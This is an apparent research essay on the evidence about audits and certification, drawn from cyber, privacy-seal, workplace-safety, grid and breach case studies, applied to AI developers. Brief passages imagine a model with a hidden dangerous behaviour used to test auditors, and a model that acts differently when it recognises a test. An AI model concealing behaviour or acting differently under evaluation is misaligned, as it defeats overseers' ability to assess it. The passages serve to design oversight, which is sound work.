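Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, randomly sampled 200 of the 10,488 software vulnerabilities in a public database for the two years before 2015. They studied the equipment, software and working practices of four small firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 would have affected at least one of the firms. The researchers judged that the five controls would fully deal with 95 of these (69%), partly deal with 40 (29%) and fail to deal with two.

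The controls fully covered between 62% and 72% of the vulnerabilities at each of the four firms, even though the firms' networks were very different. They also worked well against the most severe vulnerabilities. Installing updates promptly made the largest contribution. It also accounts for 38 of the 40 partial successes, in which the firm would be protected only once the software's maker released a fix.

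Updates can protect a firm against flaws that were unknown when the checklist was written. The hotel's manager doesn't have to understand a new flaw in a web browser, because the browser's maker understands it and sends everyone a fix. A five-item checklist can therefore cover thousands of vulnerabilities, as long as other people keep finding and repairing them.

These results come from interviews and reviews of the firms' networks, and the researchers did not carry out any attacks. They assumed that the firms would follow the scheme almost perfectly, and that attackers would work remotely with widely available tools. They left out phishing, dishonest employees and attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Such and colleagues acknowledge that a certified firm may not follow the guidelines in practice, and *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 dissertation on the scheme, notes that attackers have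 compromised prominent UK organisations that held the certificate at the time. Insurance claims are a better guide to whether certified firms suffer fewer attacks.

People who cite this research sometimes overstate its findings. A UK government evaluation of Cyber Essentials cites an earlier report by the same researchers and says the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities from the internet. That figure includes partial successes, about a third of the total in the earlier report, where a firm could remain exposed until someone released a fix.

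*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) supports the basic finding. It reports that the five controls stop most attacks at an early stage, including the ransomware incidents it examined. But once attackers get further into a network, an organisation may need other measures, such as backups, which the scheme did not require.

Controls like these should help an AI developer keep ordinary criminals away from its models. But anyone trying to steal a frontier model would probably target that company specifically or recruit one of its employees, and the researchers excluded both kinds of attack. The controls also don't affect what the model can do for someone with legitimate access.

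### What the repairs would cost

Misreporting looks like the easiest of these faults to fix. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300 from lower pollution. The harder part is persuading an industry to give up choosing its own auditors. In 2013, in every market the researchers knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

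A regulator could assign and pay the auditors of AI companies in the same way, but checking their accuracy would be harder. The Gujarat engineers typically returned to the same chimney ten days after the auditor, used the same equipment and could expect a similar reading. Two honest teams testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may get different answers because one is more skilled or has more time. If their pay depended on matching each other, they might stick to standard tests and avoid unusual ones that could reveal a new danger. The regulator would probably do better to reward a team for finding a danger that another team can reproduce.

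It would cost the scanning companies almost nothing to stop passing sites with flaws their software has already found. Each company may worry about losing customers to a more lenient competitor, so the council would have to enforce the rule on all of them. Finding the flaws that scanners miss would cost more, because it takes better software or skilled people. However, measuring how much a scanner misses is cheap. Rahaman and colleagues spent only $1,198 on scans for their whole experiment, helped by two free trials. Whoever approves AI auditors could run a similar test by giving them a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and seeing whether they find it, though preparing such a model would cost more than a few scans.

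Many of the gaps in the standards could be fixed by adding a clearer sentence, a deadline or the name of a responsible person. Others would be expensive to fix, because some old grid equipment cannot meet modern requirements and replacing it could cost millions of dollars. Compliance is already a large expense for some organisations, and one that worked with Stevens and colleagues had assigned 10% of its staff to it.

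Delay may be a bigger problem than money for AI standards. At the current pace, a frontier developer would release about ten major models during a three-year revision. Reviewers also need to know what to look for. The six researchers who found the 148 problems averaged 14 years' experience in digital security and could compare each rule with attacks that had already happened. Reviewers of a standard for catastrophic AI risk would have far fewer past failures to learn from.

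## Comparisons of certified and uncertified organisations

In Gujarat, the researchers chose at random which factories got the better audits. Most companies decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate, so those that hold one may have differed from the rest before the audit, a problem statisticians call selection.

Suppose careful firms have one accident per 100 firms each year, and careless firms have five. If 80% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of uncertified firms, the certified group will have 1.8 accidents per 100 firms and the uncertified group 4.2. Certified firms will have 57% fewer accidents, even though certification made none of them safer. Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If customers press the most dangerous industries to get certified, or dishonest firms seek certificates as cover, useful certification may look useless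 or even harmful.

A customer choosing a supplier only needs to know that careful firms tend to hold the certificate. But a regulator thinking of requiring certification of every AI developer needs to know whether certification itself reduces harm, because careless developers would then hold certificates too.

### Why a lenient seal attracts the wrong sites

In the 2000s, websites paid the company TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal to display on their sign-up and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it, using about half a million of the most popular websites. The sites' ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also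 installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for each site's traffic and type of address. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

In the same figures, about 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 17 in 10,000 trustworthy ones. By Bayes' rule, customers who saw the seal should have become slightly more suspicious of the site.

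A dishonest site has a lot to gain from looking honest, and will pay for a seal if it can get one without changing its behaviour. A strict certifier would turn the site away. TRUSTe, which certified websites, relied mainly on applicants' accounts of their own practices, and its income came from the sites it certified. Some of its requirements, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails, only repeated existing law. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any member needed to change anything.

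Edelman suggests that many customers are slow to notice, though they should eventually do so and ignore the seal, which would make it worthless to dishonest sites. TRUSTe began with reputable members, and later applicants could benefit from the trust those members had earned. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

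TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first. So the process was probably more than a formality. But TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. Giving an email address to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, brought 485 messages a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies. Part of the problem, as with the coffee pot, was therefore what the standard covered, and stricter checking against the same rules would not have fixed that.

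A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with the seal were estimated to be untrustworthy more often than those without it, though this could also be due to chance.

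BBBOnLine's strict privacy certification was hard to sell. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed to new ones. A strict certifier of frontier AI developers would have less trouble handling applications, because so few companies build these models that it could spend months on each. But if it had only five clients, losing one would hurt it far more than it would hurt a certifier with 600.

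### Injuries before and after a safety certificate

The best statistical evidence in favour of management-system certificates comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, was a management-system standard like ISO/IEC 42001.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), each additional injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard in the next two years.

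The researchers used propensity score matching to separate the certificate's effect from this head start. They estimated how likely each workplace was to become certified, then paired each certified workplace with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to become certified. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The researchers then compared how injuries changed in the two groups over several years, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if both groups start with 100 injuries a year and the uncertified group falls to 90, the certified group would presumably have fallen to 90 without certification. If it falls to 72 instead, which is 20% lower than 90, the researchers attribute that 20% to certification.

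Their actual estimate was also a 20% reduction in injuries and illnesses. Cases where the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties fell by 24%.

This is good evidence that a certified management system can reduce harm, and it supports the argument that a disciplined process finds problems. It is not proof, because matching only accounts for differences that the researchers can measure. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might seek a certificate and also make changes that would have reduced injuries without one. BSI, which sells certification, nevertheless says the research could "conclusively prove" the benefit, and Bureau Veritas, which also sells it, says the research "eliminates all doubt".

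*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found a less encouraging result. This Danish study followed 805 workplaces that became certified and 12,297 similar ones that did not. The first group had 14% fewer severe accidents than the second two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it, so the gap barely changed. The certified workplaces may have been safer all along, or they may have become safer while preparing for the audit. In the second case the standard did help, but a comparison that starts on the day of certification would not show it.

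*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found that certified workplaces also reported more effort than uncertified ones, both on safety procedures and on the hazards themselves. Both results can be true, since a workplace can put more work into safety without having fewer accidents. But the workplaces were describing their own efforts, and certified ones may have been better at describing them.

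*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified firms in Spain with 3,249 uncertified ones. The certified firms had fewer minor accidents (about 54 per 1,000 employees, compared with 62) but more deaths (0.59 per 1,000, compared with 0.05). Deaths were so rare that a handful of firms could probably produce the gap, and the model for deaths was no longer statistically significant once it included each firm's size and industry, so the gap doesn't show that certification causes deaths. The study also had no data on how accident rates changed after certification.

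The Spanish researchers found that industries with more accidents had more certified firms. This can be consistent with the American finding that safer workplaces seek certificates, because a building firm may be more likely than a bank to want a safety certificate, while the safest building firms are the most likely to get one. A study could therefore make certification look worse than it is if it ignores the industry, or better if it ignores differences between building firms.

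Even if the American estimate is right, it may not apply to catastrophic AI risk. Managers can learn from frequent injuries, but a management system has much less evidence to draw on when the harm has never happened.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Companies often keep cyberattacks quiet, which makes them harder to count than injuries. Researchers studying whether security certificates work have therefore looked at insurance claims.

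Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the UK government, reports that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. By the scheme's tenth anniversary in 2024, the figure had risen to 92%. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister's speech, presented the 92% figure as proof that the scheme improves security.

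The figure is hard to interpret because the two groups may be very different. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate (about 31,000 of more than 5 million). Organisations that volunteer for a security check are probably more careful than the rest. When Pye Tait Consulting asked certificate holders how far they would have put the five controls in place without the scheme, the average answers were between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. The evaluators suspect some overconfidence. If the answers are accurate, the controls may still prevent attacks, but certification did little to make these organisations adopt the controls.

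The insurance may also distort the comparison. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free policy included with the certificate. Certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. Uncertified organisations with the same policy presumably chose to buy it, and organisations that expect trouble are more likely to buy insurance. Some certificate holders also told the evaluators that they already had better cover elsewhere, so they might never claim on the free policy.

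Selection alone would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. Even if every certified organisation were careful and every uncertified one careless, the careless ones would have to be 12.5 times as likely to make a claim. Together with Such and colleagues' finding that the five controls deal with most common vulnerabilities, this makes it likely that Cyber Essentials prevents some claims, though we can't tell from the data how many.

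About 35% of the certificate holders in the survey said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Those organisations did not necessarily care more about security than their competitors, so an insurer could get a better comparison by setting their claims before and after the requirement against those of similar firms that never bid for such contracts. Pye Tait Consulting did not match the certified and uncertified organisations in detail. It also did not try to count attacks, partly because an organisation may go for years without one.

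### Hospitals and data breaches

For data breaches, some of the best evidence comes from American hospitals. A federal programme encouraged them to adopt electronic health records and protect the data, and hospitals declared when they had reached its "meaningful use" standards. (The programme called this attestation, but the hospital was vouching for itself.)

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) used matching and before-and-after comparisons like those in the OHSAS study. Hospitals that declared they had reached the first stage had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not continue to improve the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell, possibly because staff made mistakes while learning to use the new systems. The study found no link between the declarations and breaches by malicious insiders.

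The standards seem to have helped against outsiders and eventually against carelessness, but there was no sign that they helped against dishonest employees, whom a thief might recruit to steal a frontier model. An average of all these breaches would have hidden these differences.

An earlier study suggests that compliance may do less for organisations that already have good security. Kwon and Johnson (2013) analysed 243 hospitals in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*. In those with mature security operations, breaches made compliance worse, but compliance had no effect on actual security. A hospital with a competent security team may already be doing most of what the rules require. If the same is true of large AI developers, another certificate would make little difference to their security, even if it would help a small company that is just starting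 to think about security.

### How many catastrophes a study would need

These researchers could all count their outcomes because junk mail, injuries and data breaches happen often, but catastrophes would be much harder to study. Suppose an uncertified firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year, and certification cuts that to 1 in 20,000.

Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference that is not there, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For two groups of equal size, the number of firm-years needed in each group (one firm observed for one year is one firm-year) is approximately:

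n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + q) / (p − q)²

Here p is the yearly risk without certification and q is the yearly risk with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.00005, the comparison needs about 470,000 firm-years in each group.

If researchers could follow all 31,294 organisations that held Cyber Essentials in early 2024, and as many uncertified ones, the study would take 15 years. It would take nearly 1,600 years with 300 workplaces in each group, roughly as many as in the OHSAS study, and 47,000 years with ten certified frontier developers and ten uncertified ones.

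The study would also need about 70 catastrophes, 47 of them at uncertified firms and the rest at certified ones, and people would act before that many had occurred.

For comparison, if the harm affected one firm in ten each year, the same formula would give about 470 firm-years in each group, which 300 workplaces could supply in less than two years. A more effective certificate would make the rare event easier to study, but even if certification prevented nine catastrophes out of ten, researchers would still need about 106,000 firm-years in each group.

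These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two groups are otherwise alike, that nobody hides a failure, and that failures are independent. If several companies build on the same AI model, one flaw could cause failures at all of them, and counting each company separately would overstate the evidence.

Researchers could instead study smaller, more frequent failures, but these are a guide to catastrophes only if both have the same causes. In the Spanish data, certified firms had fewer minor accidents but no fewer deaths. Some industrial sites have also had low injury rates shortly before a major accident. Within a few years, researchers could find out whether certified AI developers have fewer stolen passwords or report incidents sooner, but they would still need a reason to think that such companies are less likely to release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

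## Field studies of what audits do to attention

Critics of certification fear displacement, in which compliance work on some risks takes attention, money or authority away from another. Injury and breach figures don't record what staff would have done with the hours they spent on an audit. If an AI developer's best security engineer spends March collecting screenshots for the auditor, no statistic will show the suspicious login that nobody looked into. Researchers have looked for displacement mostly by interviewing people who go through audits, and occasionally by watching them work.

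### Rules that staff ignore and rules that do not help

Sociologists had a theory of why this might happen long before the field studies. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. For example, a hospital with an impressive quality department may find it easier to attract funding. When the expected procedures get in the way, managers keep them on paper and let the professionals carry on as before, which works best when nobody inspects too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and described much formal structure as "myth and ceremony".

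Inspection then became much more common, particularly in British public services. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations responded by making themselves auditable. Written procedures, signed forms and counts of completed tasks are easier to check than good judgement, so organisations produce more of them. An AI researcher who notices a model behaving oddly may leave less for an auditor to examine than a colleague who fills in the monthly risk form. Power thought that an organisation might hand the audit to a few specialists and shield everyone else from it, or that the audit might gradually change what staff regard as their job.

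Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule but its staff do not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, they follow the rule carefully but it does little to achieve its purpose. A company that requires complicated passwords has policy–practice decoupling if nobody uses them, and means–ends decoupling if everyone uses them but writes them on sticky notes. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to spread as outside scrutiny increased, because scrutiny makes it harder to ignore a rule openly.

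A better auditor can expose policy–practice decoupling, as the engineers who remeasured pollution in Gujarat did. But means–ends decoupling can survive an honest and competent audit, because the staff are doing what the standard requires. It may also waste more time, since a company that ignores a useless rule spends no time following it. Where results are hard to measure, managers may not discover for years that a rule is useless, and a developer that has never had a catastrophe can't easily tell which of its procedures prevented one.

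### Paperwork on building sites

*Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) reports both kinds of problem in Australian safety audits and sorts the failures into five categories: workers took no part in the audit, companies produced paperwork for its own sake, managers pursued the score instead of safety, people were confused about the criteria, and auditors lacked independence or skill. Accident investigators have made some of the same complaints.

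Safety researchers call the useless part of this work "safety clutter". *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from a 2018 paper by Rae and colleagues, who applied it to procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. In 2019, Rae and Provan drew a related distinction between "safety work", which people do to manage safety and demonstrate compliance (such as signing a form about falls), and "the safety of work", which means preventing harm on the job (such as by fixing a guard rail).

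Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, from contractors, clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. One contractor had been through nine audits in 20 days. Another dealt with four or five external auditors a year, who disagreed about what its safety system should contain, so the company kept rewriting it. A third interviewee sometimes spent 70% of the week on administration and 30% on site.

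The paperwork grows partly because people add to it after each incident and rarely take anything out. Managers fear that if they drop a document and an accident follows, a regulator or court will blame them. The consultant said that "by trying to cover everything, we cover nothing". An employers' representative described safety instructions that had reached 60 to 90 pages. Nobody read them, so workers also had to fill in a short card covering the same hazards. Another company had installed trackers that showed where its vehicles were at any moment, but drivers still had to complete the old journey forms.

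People who dislike paperwork may exaggerate how much of it they do, so direct observation is useful. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, published in June 2026 by AIHS, an Australian institute for safety professionals, describes a study by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues. They held focus groups with 29 construction safety professionals and spent about 200 hours watching work on 11 sites. One participant needed more than 90 minutes each morning to complete overlapping forms. A supervisor reported that one crew had heard identical information about the same task at three meetings in a day.

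The researchers concluded that clutter usually depends on how people carry out an activity, so a briefing that protects workers at one company may waste time at another. They call this conditional clutter, because a company can fix it by shortening the briefing or holding it at a better time. Other practices, such as using a site's overall injury rate to judge the risk of serious injuries, have little value however well people perform them.

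Together the studies make it very likely that safety procedures take skilled people away from hazards, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone gets hurt as a result. AIHS notes that the researchers did not establish a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries or deaths, although its headline suggests a firmer conclusion. The studies also share an author, Helen Lingard. Several building contractors, who might welcome less paperwork, helped fund the Australian interviews, but union officials and regulators made many of the same complaints as the contractors. Lim and colleagues add that nobody has tested what happens when a company removes the supposed clutter, some of which may protect people.

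### Security rules for the electricity grid

The North American electricity grid is a closer comparison for an AI developer's security. Stevens and colleagues found some of their gaps in its cybersecurity standards, which have been mandatory since 2008, and companies that break them can be fined. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 American professionals who had worked with the standards for an average of 15 years. Nineteen had implemented the standards, eight had audited companies against them and 11 had helped to draft them.

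All 22 agreed that preparing for an audit takes a lot of time. One knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly one person's working year. Sixteen said that some utilities pull staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought the security benefit did not justify the effort. Nine described rehearsals. In one company's mock audits, a consultant plays a hostile auditor and then an overly friendly one, who gets staff to discuss things they should keep to themselves.

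The standards require utilities to look for new software patches every 35 days. One participant, who had worked as an auditor, implementer, consultant and drafter, thought this was probably the industry's biggest waste of time. Software makers often don't say which patches concern security, so staff have to work it out and document that they did. Yet Such and colleagues found that prompt updates were the most useful of the five Cyber Essentials controls. Patching can therefore be valuable and cluttered, depending on how much effort goes into installing updates and how much into proving that somebody reviewed them.

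Fourteen participants complained that the standards allow no errors. One pointed out that a utility that gets 99.9% of its patches right is still in violation and has to report the one it missed. A missed patch on an unimportant machine can then take attention away from a serious weakness elsewhere.

Incident reporting, one of the few safeguards against unforeseen hazards, also worked poorly. Everyone interviewed found it unclear which incidents to report. Utilities must report attempts to break in, but there may be thousands of these a day, so a company could report every trivial attempt or almost nothing. Eight participants said that utilities hesitate to report promptly because they do not trust the authorities or know what will happen after they report.

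But all 22 also valued the standards as a minimum level of security for the industry. *Beyond regulatory capture* (Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg, 2018) suggests why companies might need mandatory standards. Companies tend to ignore a risk they create when it is spread over many people and may not materialise for years, and a mandatory standard makes someone responsible for dealing with it.

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg also studied the history of the grid standards and the debate over them, and argued that regulation helps to create expertise. People developed some of their knowledge of the grid while working out what the rules should be. Critics of regulation often assume instead that the experts already exist inside the industry, so regulators must either borrow their knowledge or do without it. In their review of earlier research, Sahin and colleagues report that implementing the standards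 helped to bridge the divide between office-computing specialists and the engineers who run power equipment.

A companion study by the same two researchers assessed the standards' effect on security. The standards reduced many but not all of the grid's cybersecurity risks and may sometimes have made them worse, according to *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), a summary from CIRI, a research institute at the University of Illinois.

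There is less evidence that compliance won security teams more money. One person Sahin and colleagues interviewed described buying and installing new tools to meet the standards, and said getting them through the budget could take a couple of years. Another recalled that a fine of about $10 million on one utility got the whole industry's attention, and 17 interviewees considered fines essential. A security manager can presumably use the threat of a fine to get money from a reluctant board. But some utilities hired people mainly to produce documents, and it isn't clear whether spending on finding and fixing weaknesses rose overall.

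The interviews were about difficulties with the standards, so the number of complaints does not show whether the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Most participants had also been audited. Their accounts are good evidence that displacement happens at some utilities, but not of how common it is.

### When an audit creates attention

The effect of an audit depends largely on what people would be doing without it. If a small utility has nobody working on security, an audit can't displace much security work, and may lead the utility to hire somebody. Seven of the grid professionals thought small utilities needed detailed instructions, while one said large ones generally prefer to work out their own methods. This fits Kwon and Johnson's finding that compliance had no effect on actual security at hospitals whose security operations were already mature.

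Small organisations also have the least time to spare. An audit that takes 2,000 hours would take up a full year of work for a company's only security specialist, but only 10% of a ten-person team's year and 1% of a 100-person team's. So an audit might persuade a small company to hire its first specialist and then leave that person no time for security. Hiring a second person to handle the documents would solve the problem, if the company can afford it.

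A frontier developer can easily afford that, but it can't easily hire more people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Compliance staff could keep the audit from taking up these specialists' time, as Power described. But the auditor would then be questioning people who know much less about the danger, which may make the audit shallow.

More knowledgeable auditors would help. Sixteen of the grid professionals said that some auditors came from office computing and knew too little about power equipment, so utilities spent part of the audit teaching them. At an AI company, one of the scarce specialists would probably have to do that teaching. An auditor who already understands dangerous capabilities would need less of the specialists' time and could ask them harder questions.

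It also matters whether anyone besides the auditor uses the evidence. A developer needs an accurate list of the people who can copy its most capable model, so an audit that requires this list directs attention to a real danger. Time spent on a risk form that only the auditor will read is probably wasted. Twelve of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed wanted easier ways to gather evidence, and one suggested collecting it automatically. Automation would reduce the effort spent on records that only the auditor reads, but it would not make them useful.

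Twelve participants also saw promise in audits that concentrate on the equipment whose failure would do the most damage, instead of treating every requirement alike. Six warned that this could cause problems, partly because an auditor without experience of utilities may misjudge the risks. Fourteen discussed auditing utilities less often if they had done well in previous audits. That would save good companies time, but a frontier AI developer's clean record on everyday failures would be a poor reason to examine its most dangerous work less often.

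### A test for displacement at an AI developer

Suppose 20 people at a developer test models for dangerous capabilities and investigate odd behaviour, and the company decides to seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An observer could record how those 20 people spend their time for several months before preparation starts, during the audit and for several months afterwards.

If the team spends 600 hours a week on dangerous capabilities before the audit and 480 while preparing for it, the audit takes 120 hours a week away from that work, or 1,200 hours over ten weeks. If the team then returns to 600 hours and the audit persuades managers to hire another tester, who works about 2,000 hours a year, the new tester will have added more hours within a year than the audit took away. If the team stays at 480 hours because somebody has to maintain the new documents, the loss is permanent.

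The comparison would have to allow for the release schedule, since testers are usually busiest just before a new model comes out. A developer with several teams could bring them into the audit at different times, in random order, and compare those preparing for it with those still waiting. The observer should also record each team's computing budget and its power to delay a release, because a team can lose either without losing hours, and both matter more than time.

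Hours also don't show whether people are looking in the right places. An observer would learn most by tracking strange findings that no requirement covers. Suppose a tester notices, a week before the auditor arrives, that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. The observer could time how long it takes for somebody to explain the finding or decide to ignore it, and compare that with similar findings at quieter times of the year. The audit is displacing attention if such findings take longer to deal with around audits, or if testers stop recording them for fear of awkward questions. It is creating attention if the findings reach a senior manager sooner and more of them lead to changes in the model or its safeguards.

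Interviews alone would not settle this, because staff may resent an audit that helps them or enjoy one that achieves nothing. Someone would have to sit with the testers, as the construction researchers did on building sites, and compare what they see with the company's records. The developer could also have a randomly chosen half of its teams stop producing one suspect document, then check whether the teams still producing it catch any problems that the others miss.

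## Security certificates that failed

Companies rarely let researchers watch an audit, but after a serious breach, investigators and opposing lawyers often get to read the records. Those records can show whether the problem was the standard, the scope, the auditor's evidence, the auditor's independence or how others relied on the result.

### Target's missing barriers

In September 2013 an assessor found that the American retailer Target complied with PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. Two months later criminals broke into Target's network. They copied about 40 million card numbers from its tills and took personal details of up to 70 million customers.

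*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, reconstructs the attack. The thieves stole a password from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's systems for billing and project management. From there they reached the tills and installed software that copied card details from the tills' memory. Target's recently bought monitoring system raised alarms about the malicious software, but nobody acted on them. The company learned of the theft from the Department of Justice in mid-December.

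The journalist Brian Krebs later obtained a report by consultants from Verizon, whom Target had hired days after discovering the breach. They found that nothing stopped someone elsewhere on the network from reaching the tills. In one test, they hacked a deli counter scale and used it to communicate with tills in a different store. They cracked 86% of about 547,000 passwords within a week. Target would not confirm that the report was genuine.

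If it was, the fault was probably in the assessor's evidence. Staff can start ignoring alarms overnight, but a chain of nearly 1,800 stores is unlikely to lose the barriers inside its network in two months. The standard recommended such barriers but did not strictly require them. The audit was supposed to cover a company's whole network unless barriers allowed part of it to be left out. An assessor who wrongly believed that the barriers worked would therefore have examined too little. Target's assessment is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the assessor made this mistake or a different one.

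The courts did not settle the question either. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, the security company they said had assessed Target, but soon withdrew the case. In 2017 Target paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia, and agreed to separate its card data from the rest of its network.

### Whether a compliant company has ever been breached

After a breach like Target's, the card industry usually says that the victim was not really compliant at the time. A senior Visa executive said in 2009 that investigators had yet to find a breached company that was compliant when the breach happened. She was speaking after thieves stole card data from Heartland Payment Systems, a processor that had passed its assessment the year before. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* said the same of every breached company its investigators had examined in ten years.

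The claim may well be true, but it is very easy to satisfy. The standard has hundreds of detailed requirements, and a company has to meet all of them all the time. If a careful company meets each of 300 requirements 99% of the time, and lapses are independent, it will be fully compliant only about 5% of the time. An investigator who looks for a lapse after a breach will nearly always find one, whether or not it helped the attackers. Some requirements, such as reviewing logs daily and responding to alarms, also make it difficult to suffer a long breach without breaking a rule.

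Card companies also have a financial reason to conclude that a breached retailer broke the security standard, because they can then charge it for losses. The shoe and clothing retailer Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to recover about $13 million, denying that it had broken the standard. The two companies settled, so no court decided whether Genesco had complied.

The claim could still be tested properly. Every day, companies would automatically record their firewall settings, software versions and access rights, and store the records where an intruder could not change them. After a breach, assessors would grade the victim's records from the day before the attack, mixed with records from similar companies that had no breach, without knowing which company had been breached. If they graded even one victim as fully compliant, that would disprove the claim.

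Non-compliance among breached companies is evidence that the standard works only if unbreached companies are compliant more often. Verizon found that only about one company in five was still fully compliant when it checked between annual assessments. If compliance made no difference, about one victim in five should be compliant too, and the chance of finding none among 20 victims would be only about 1%, so finding none would be good evidence that the standard works. But if the assessors failed 95% of the unbreached companies as well, 20 non-compliant victims would be unsurprising, since chance alone would produce that result 36% of the time. Verizon did report that breached companies generally met fewer requirements than its other clients, which is evidence for the standard, although its investigators knew which companies had been breached, and this could have influenced their findings.

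Even if the industry is right, its reply defends the standard by implying that a certificate can be wrong or expired. A bank deciding in October 2013 whether to trust Target could see only the September result, and could not wait for an investigator to explain in January which of these had happened. In an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, scanning companies passed a shop with known flaws, which suggests that some results are wrong on the day they are issued.

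### DigiNotar and the people who had never heard of it

When a browser connects to a bank or an email service, it uses a digital certificate to check that the site is not an impostor. The certificate is a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. (This is unrelated to certifying that an organisation meets a standard.) In 2011 browsers trusted hundreds of these authorities, and almost any of them could vouch for any website.

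DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government. The accounting firm PwC audited it against a European standard for such companies, and it passed. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke in and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that worked for all of Google's sites. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the certificate, nearly all of them Iranian.

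Fox-IT's interim report (2011) lists elementary faults. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers that investigators examined had no antivirus protection. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak. Security specialists had warned about all these problems for years, so an auditor would not have needed foresight to find them. The auditor's evidence was again inadequate, because an audit of procedures could show that DigiNotar had rules for issuing certificates without showing that an outsider could not issue them too.

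A second check, an outside security audit, also failed. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public or the browser makers. Its parent company, VASCO, later said the audit had concluded at the time that every false certificate had been cancelled, but the one for Google had not been. An Iranian user discovered it in late August because Google's Chrome browser had its own list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

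Most of the victims had no connection with DigiNotar. Neither Google nor Gmail users in Tehran had chosen it. Browser makers had accepted it partly because it passed its audits, and their decision applied to everyone who used those browsers. Even a strict audit of Google would not have helped. Because browsers trusted hundreds of authorities equally, the security of the whole system depended on the weakest one. If each of 300 authorities had a 99.5% chance of getting through a year without a serious intrusion, there was only a 22% chance that all of them would.

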